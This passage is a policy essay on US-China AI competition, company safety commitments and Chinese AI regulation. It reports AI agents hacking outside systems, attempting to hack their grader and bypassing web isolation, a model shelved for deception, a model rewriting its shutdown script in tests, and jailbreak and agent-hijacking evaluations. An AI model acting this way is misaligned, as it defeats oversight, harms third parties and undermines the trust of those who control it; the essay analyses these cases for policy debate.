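Losing public support can slow AI directly by making data centres harder to build. Local governments in America usually have to approve the land use, and residents can object in person. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of projects that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition between late March and June 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre project. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres had become a prominent issue in the midterm elections by the autumn of 2026.

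The total overstates the loss, because most of the projects were only delayed and a company can often build elsewhere. Tucson's developer kept pursuing its project without the city. But delays matter, because America's main advantage is compute. If a year of opposition kept 10% of planned computing power out of use, and compute were growing fourfold a year, America would be set back about four weeks, several times the setback that Alexander's 2% estimate implies for safety laws.

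Most of the opponents are worried about power and jobs rather than rogue AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. SB 53 addresses none of these. Requiring companies to pay for their own power plants and grid connections might win more support for construction, although it would make each data centre more expensive.

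One advantage of China's weaker safeguards is that it can build over local objections more easily. An American government could try to copy this by taking building decisions away from towns and counties. But 64% of adults already say AI is moving too fast, so doing that could turn a local dispute into a national one.

### Could American caution encourage caution in China?

Alexander's last argument is that China has its own debate about whether it can be careful and still compete. If Washington took safety seriously, Chinese officials and scientists who favour caution would no longer face the objection that the Americans were ignoring safety. Both countries might then take fewer risks, and America would lose less of its lead by being careful.

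Zhang and Du write that Beijing fears slowing down would leave it even further behind, so it might instead treat American caution as a chance to catch up. Recent history gives little support to either prediction. Trump repealed Biden's main AI safety order in January 2025, yet that September a Chinese standards body published an expanded AI safety framework, with more on the danger of losing control of AI. This suggests that Chinese caution depends more on what Beijing fears at home than on the American example.

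## Do company safety commitments survive competition?

AI companies have mostly kept the safety commitments that delayed them by a few weeks, and weakened those that could have made them stop while their rivals continued. The theory of technology races predicts roughly this, although OpenAI was more cautious in the autumn of 2026 than the simplest theory suggests. American safety laws require little more than disclosure, so the decision to hold back a dangerous model is still mostly up to the company that built it.

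### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

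A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *d* to the follower, since that is the chance its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if:

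*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing, which is *d*/*e* (the gap divided by enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same gap, it chooses safety of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, and complete safety if enmity is 0.2 or less.

Halving the gap therefore reduces safety as much as doubling the enmity. Only the follower's enmity matters, because the follower decides whether to undercut. If the teams are countries, America's safety depends partly on how much Beijing would mind an American victory, so export controls could raise or lower it. If they widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised Beijing's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, American safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. These numbers are only illustrative. The formula doesn't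 measure the gap in months, so nobody can plug in America's lead of four to six months.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. Suppose each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ*. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), again capped at 1. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 1.

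| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they can then plan only for an average race, while a team that knows a rival is close has a strong reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

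AI companies are closest to the bottom row, since public benchmarks show roughly who is ahead. But the result is about knowledge of capabilities, so it is not an argument against companies checking one another's safety.

The model leaves out a lot. In it, the race happens once, the winner takes everything, and no customer, employee or government punishes a reckless team. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, but OpenAI's work on human feedback made its models both safer and more useful.

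### What later models changed

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same formulas to study a promise by the winner to share its profits. With two teams, enmity of 1 and known capabilities, the table implies average safety of one third. Each team wins half the time, so its expected payoff is one sixth, compared with one half if both took full precautions. Such a promise would make losing less bad, provided rivals believed it. If it cut enmity from 1 to 0.4, a leader with a gap of 0.2 could raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.5.

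*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) drops the assumption of a single, winner-takes-all contest. Teams race over many rounds and share the market in proportion to their speed, but a reckless team may get caught and earn nothing that round. Suppose recklessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast. Against one careful rival, it gets 60% of the market instead of 50% if it isn't caught. If its chance of getting caught is above one in six, its expected share falls below 50%, and it would do better that round by being careful. This example leaves out the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first, both of which would make recklessness more tempting. But it shows how audits and reporters, by raising the chance of getting caught, could change a company's behaviour without slowing its rivals.

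*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave with the same speeds. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which raised their own risk of a setback. Willingness to take risks did not fully explain the unsafe choices. Participants also responded to their opponent's moves, feared falling behind, and tended to continue as they had begun. An unsafe move endangered only the person who made it, so the game did not capture the main concern about AI companies, which is that they also put other people at risk.

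Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled a race between three companies. In his main scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule limiting how much compute each company could put into research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

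The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate. Gan also set the strength of competition so that companies in the model would put half their compute into research. The result therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain that behaviour, not that competition causes it. The slower path is also extreme. By Gan's formula, taking 69 months means cutting research from 50% of compute to about 0.06%.

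His finding about one company acting alone depends less on the exact numbers. If one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry becomes much less safe than it would under a rule for every company. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. This is almost the opposite of the 2013 result, because ignorance can calm a team that would otherwise race, but it also prevents teams that have agreed to slow down from checking that the others are doing so.

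### Promises with exit clauses

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the precautions they require. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had shifted, publicly acknowledge the change, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had included a similar exception since October 2024.

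The usual defence of such clauses is that a company adds little danger if a rival has already released something just as dangerous. That makes sense for some kinds of misuse. For example, if anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second model that gives the same instructions may do little extra harm. The defence makes less sense for loss of control, because each company's model is a separate chance for something to go wrong. If two models each have an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%, almost double the risk from one model.

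Anthropic went further in February 2026. It dropped its unconditional promise, in place since 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Under the revised policy, it promised to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

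By its own account, competition weakened Anthropic's most important commitment. The new condition is close to what the 2013 model predicts, since only a company with a lead can be careful without falling behind. It also lets Anthropic judge whether it is ahead, and in a close race any company can say that it isn't. Nobody can tell how much a pause would have hurt Anthropic, because the company changed the promise before it had to keep it.

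Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. In a passage quoted in a commentary on Amodei's first essay on pacing, the company said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation it considers missing. Gan's model supports this argument. But outsiders had valued the old promise because it did not depend on what other companies did.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

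The most serious failure of 2026 involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and data. A large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. According to Amodei, some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

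The attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, but admits that it has had similar, less severe incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had also disclosed an incident.

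It is less clear that competition caused the failure at OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. A company in a hurry might well ignore warnings, but organisations with little competition do so too, as NASA did before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

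OpenAI then paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

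During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cited a newspaper report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

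The two pauses would have delayed OpenAI by about 25 days even if they had stopped all its work, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. America's lead over China probably changed little, because Google and Anthropic kept working. The caution does not seem to have frightened investors either. In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu, even as its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

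In the 2013 model, a company with equally capable rivals takes almost no precautions, so OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the simplest version of the theory. The later model, in which reckless teams risk getting caught, fits better. After the Hugging Face incident, another escape could have driven away OpenAI's customers and led to new laws. The decision was also partly ordinary quality control, since few businesses want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

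Safety commitments are harder to keep when a model works well for customers but endangers other people. Anthropic faced something like this in the spring, when it gave up revenue by keeping Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability. These cases show that companies will sometimes delay a release at some cost to themselves, but not that a company would stop for a year or before its first serious accident.

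### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In his September essay, Amodei argued that even careful companies were now moving too fast. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers could make good use of extra time.

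His plan for pacing would let companies go on training models. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. They would check safety practices and training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
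- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

The middle step could violate American competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. The pact between companies that David Sacks suggested could therefore be challenged in court. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

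It also has a time limit. Bauschard explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If America is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *v* of China's pace, China catches up after *L*/(1 − *v*) months. With a five-month lead and three quarters of China's pace, America is caught after 20 months, having made 15 months of progress and gained five months for safety. At half China's pace, America is caught after ten months and still gains five months for safety.

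Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", which is far more than the present lead allows. His plan depends on widening the lead or getting China to slow down too. Anthropic hopes tighter controls will produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be enough. China might also slow down somewhat anyway, because it would have fewer American advances to copy.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. He argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times China's compute, not a few months' lead in research, and that pacing might slow the country little or not at all overall. As AI takes over more research, extra chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. He considers the objection that China could pool its compute while America could not. If three American companies split their country's compute equally, each would still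 have three times as much as all of China. He also considers other risks, including a failure of export controls, which would remove much of this advantage.

Amodei has changed his emphasis. In his earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. He still believes this could happen, but now thinks America has room to slow down somewhat and must do so.

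*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, turned the plan into principles for legislation. Developers would assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI largely without people, and would pace frontier development more generally. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, a clear change from the bill Anthropic circulated in October. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and says it has taken some first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

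### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a media scholar at George Washington University, thinks AI companies should not decide the pace of frontier AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the commercial race, and that the company can drop them when they get in its way. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, while Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, had put off doing the same.

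Karpf's most useful criticism is that the embedded evaluators might not be independent of Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator who works at Anthropic for a fraction of its employees' pay might soon apply for a job there. If Anthropic's backers paid the evaluators as much as its employees earn, the evaluators would have a financial reason to please the company. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron's fraud came to light in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority held by METR, one of the evaluators Amodei has in mind.

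An evaluator could still publish its findings if its contract allowed that. But Karpf is right that a company could end a voluntary arrangement just when the evaluator became troublesome. He is less fair when he says that Amodei simply trusts the industry to regulate itself. Even the first essay called on governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and the second proposed federal law. The remaining disagreement is about how much influence companies should have over the rules. Legislators need what a company learns from testing dangerous models, but the company also knows which rules would hurt its competitors most.

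In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes letting a citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both governments and AI companies. It might have a stronger claim to speak for the people whom AI puts at risk. But it would need governments to enforce its decisions, most importantly those of the United States and China, which are racing each other to develop AI.

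Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to Amodei's whole strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that it makes sense only if careful management and moderate caution can reduce the dangers of AI to an acceptable level, and complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. If that assumption is wrong, a company that builds superintelligence carefully may still lose control of it, and one that races to the front to set a good example encourages others to race. Mowshowitz still supports much of the November plan, including its protection of state laws and of people's right to sue, and agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

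### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two days before the end of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino, it says that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems
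- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements or penalties. It mentions only that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

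A company that signs the accord and does nothing would break no new law. It could face some legal risk if it falsely told customers it had an independent auditor, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. The accord also gives journalists and employees a public standard to hold the companies to. But Deutscher points out that the signatories already followed several of the practices, and their controls had not prevented the summer's incidents.

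Gan identifies a deeper limit in the accord. It asks for audits but does not restrict speed, so each company still gains as much as before by moving faster. In his main scenario, even a rule that made every company put 25% of its compute into safety would leave a 54% chance of catastrophe. The exact figure deserves little confidence, for the same reasons as his other estimates. But his broader point is sound, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules even if those rules let it move too fast.

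Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That is a generous reading, because the accord doesn't specify how much access evaluators should have. His would have continuous access, but each signatory can instead choose an outside auditor who visits once a year and sees only what the company decides to show.

### Is there a race to the top?

Amodei hopes competition can also spread good practices. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of something responsible it has done. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in doing the same. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

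The early history of safety frameworks supports him. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own. But governments organised that summit, so market forces don't fully explain the spread of frameworks. Exceptions also spread. OpenAI added its clause about reckless rivals six months after Anthropic added one.

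Amodei's story about recruits also has a weakness. Mowshowitz suggests that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, and so give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. That might do no harm if it led those companies to adopt good practices, but they would have less reason to keep them once they learned that recruits didn't care so much.

The race to the top seems to work best for practices that are easy to adopt and visible. A company can publish a framework or admit an evaluator without falling behind its rivals, and can tell recruits that it has done so. A rival that copied the pledge to pause, however, might have had to give up months of progress. Anthropic, the company most committed to setting an example, withdrew that pledge when keeping it seemed to require too great a sacrifice. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded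 favourably to Amodei's September essay, but doing so required no sacrifice from them.

Amodei admits that a company sets a stronger example when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. *Two Anthropics*, a blog essay, argues that the company's commercial growth now conflicts with its claim to push rivals to improve. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, the month it dropped the pledge. The timing doesn't prove that investors caused the change, but a more valuable company has more to lose by stopping. Mowshowitz notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could try to influence the industry without trying to lead it, and would speed up the race less.

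The recruits' influence may not last, either. They can demand good behaviour because companies need them. If AI does more of the research, as Amodei expects, companies will need fewer people, and losing a good candidate to a more careful rival will matter less to a company.

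## What limits does China place on its own AI?

China restricts its AI more than people who want America to drop its safeguards usually assume. A company needs government approval to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, a requirement no American state imposes. But regulators mostly check political content and leave companies free to train powerful models and use them internally. Testing for risks such as weapons development, hacking and loss of control is still largely up to each lab, and Chinese labs publish little of it.

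### How a chatbot gets to market

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with several other authorities in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, according to China Daily. They cover services for the public in mainland China and require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". They do not apply to research or to models that companies build only for their own staff.

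The consultancy AppInChina describes two routes to market in its guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. A company that develops, fine-tunes or runs its own model must pass a security assessment and file the service with the CAC. A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has filed needs just a lighter registration with a local office. Many companies must also file the underlying algorithm separately, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Once a product is live, it must display its filing or registration number.

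Filing works much like licensing, because a company can't lawfully launch a service until the regulator accepts its application. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed the process in 2025, bringing the total to 748. The total reached 988 by the end of June 2026, as the pace rose slightly from about 37 a month to 40. These counts leave out companies that failed or gave up.

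The national standard that guides this process is aimed at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to a translation by CSET. An earlier version, from February 2024, shows roughly what companies have to demonstrate. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is violations of core socialist values, such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it is supposed to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics.

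None of the five groups deals specifically with biological weapons or a model that escapes human control.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC punished two apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the labelling rules. Both belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies.

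Other changes have been more modest. China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the clause created no new legal requirements. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that rules on AI companions ban virtual partners for minors, but that officials dropped some of the demands companies would have found hardest to meet.

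In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)). This would limit Chinese AI companies, but it would mainly keep technology in China and do little to make models safer.

### Political control and safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for political stability as well as for preventing accidents. An American who hears about a new Chinese rule on AI *anquan* might therefore assume that it requires tests for dangerous abilities when it is about censorship.

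But Chinese officials have begun to pay more attention to the dangers that worry Western safety researchers. On 14 September 2026, TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment to attack real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the developer of an open-weight model can't repair every copy after release.

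The same document makes promoting AI development the first priority and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks to China's AI. It isn't binding, but in an interview published in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called it guidance that regulators can still use as a yardstick. Binding rules may follow. By November, China was preparing safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable for them.

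In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must remain under human control and warned of "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, identifies this as Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI in particular. She isn't sure what he meant by it, because Chinese officials also use "control" to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for Chinese technology.

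Xi repeated the point about human control in Washington in September. But *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) points out that neither government agreed to slow anything down. So Beijing accepts some limits on how companies release AI but rejects any limit on how fast the country develops it.

### Who enforces the rules?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main enforcer, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. This helps explain why China's limits on AI put content first. The CAC can act quickly and on a large scale. It said that in the first phase of a 2025 campaign it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules.

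Chinese courts can also hold companies to account. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a safari park to delete the facial data of a law professor who had bought an annual pass. But someone who objected to police cameras would have much less chance in court. China's privacy law lets the authorities use facial recognition in public places for public security, and judges answer to the party. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then head of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

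The other institutions that might check the state are no more independent. The national legislature has never voted down a bill from the leadership, no opposition party can campaign against surveillance, and censors can remove a newspaper's investigation within hours. Companies have far more influence than ordinary citizens and can sometimes persuade officials to soften a rule, as they apparently did with the one on AI companions.

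### What safety tests have found

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI labs, wrote in May 2026 that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. None had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, later found similarly little disclosure when it reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released by 15 September 2026. The companies had published safety results for 31 of those models, and for only nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

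The 3.6% figure probably makes the labs look worse than they are. The companies released about 95 models each, most of which can't have been frontier models, and some labs may test in private. Even so, the Chinese government has not made its leading labs publish tests for weapons risks, though it requires every public chatbot to pass a political test.

In September 2025 the American government's CAISI ran the best-known test of a Chinese model's safeguards. It gave models malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those based on American models to obey an attacker's instructions. The publisher had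 an interest in a large gap, since the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates", but the gap is too big to dismiss for that reason.

CAISI's results for 2026 models are more mixed. In July it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and that no publicly known attack could hijack it. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI had it work step by step on exploiting software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't refuse to attempt cyberattacks.

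The comparison was slightly unfair to Z.ai. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its online service, while the American models had their filters switched on. But anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without those filters, and can then retrain it to remove the refusals.

The most detailed recent test is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, but agreed the fee in advance and had no say over the findings. Concordia AI found that the model was much safer than its predecessor and less capable of serious harm than the best Chinese and American models. However, when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails (extra filters around the model) recovered 18 to 47 of those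 points.

In tests without guardrails, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% in tests with guardrails. The model often recognised that it was in this kind of test, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

Some American and European companies also have poor safety records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so it has reason to grade harshly, but that would apply to all three companies.

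Weaker safeguards proved useful in one case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because their guardrails apparently could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### What Chinese labs have promised

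The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for frontier AI risks in July 2025. It resembles the if-then commitments of American labs. Researchers test a model for dangerous abilities and place it in a green, yellow or red zone. A model in the red zone should not be deployed until its developer has reduced the risk. No model reached the red zone in the first round of tests.

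Seventeen companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, China Daily reports. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, runs its own safety tests, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that it added frontier risks to them in February 2026.

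Some labs became more careful during 2026. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages because of the model's hacking ability, though the company admitted that it would lose control over changes to the model once the weights were public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's help with cyberattacks and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. Earlier in the year, Concordia AI had found through its monitoring that labs were getting better at preventing misuse but making no progress on the risk of losing control of AI systems.

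Interviews for Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* fit that pattern. They indicated that Chinese labs treated safety mainly as compliance and that regulators cared most about content and information security. If so, labs will probably not do much more about loss of control until the government requires it.

### Delay and the effects of censorship

Registration usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. That is 12 to 30 times the five-day delay that Scott Alexander's estimate implies for American state laws. In an early example, Baidu presented its first chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the whole Chinese public until 31 August.

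A company that waits as long as Baidu did loses customers in China, but it can continue its research, because the registry does not cover internal use or services abroad. The registry also doesn't usually list new versions of a model, which suggests that a company can often update an approved service without another long wait. Moonshot releases a major model every six months, which would be hard to do if each one had to wait five months for permission.

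The effect of censorship on quality is harder to measure. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Beijing censors. It reported that the new version was about as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning, so censorship had probably not weakened R1 in those areas. The comparison can't rule out damage from censored training data, which retraining might not repair.

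Censorship may also affect the code a model writes. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary tests. The figure rose to 27% when testers told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Training R1 to treat Tibet as a dangerous subject may have caused this increase, probably without its developers intending it. This is one result about one model, from a company that sells protection against such flaws.

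These limits most clearly reduce the models' accuracy. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Such errors matter to someone studying Chinese history, but much less to a company that wants help with its software, which may be why Chinese models have sold well abroad.

### The technology crackdown

The most expensive limits on Chinese technology companies came before the rules for chatbots. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest in history at the time. Over the next year regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power, investigated the taxi app Didi days after it listed in New York, and banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit.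 Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

Investors also put less money into Chinese AI, according to successive editions of Stanford's AI Index.

| Year | Private AI investment, United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $52.9 billion | $17.2 billion | 3 to 1 |
| 2022 | $47.4 billion | $13.4 billion | 4 to 1 |
| 2023 | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | 9 to 1 |
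| 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | 12 to 1 |
| 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |

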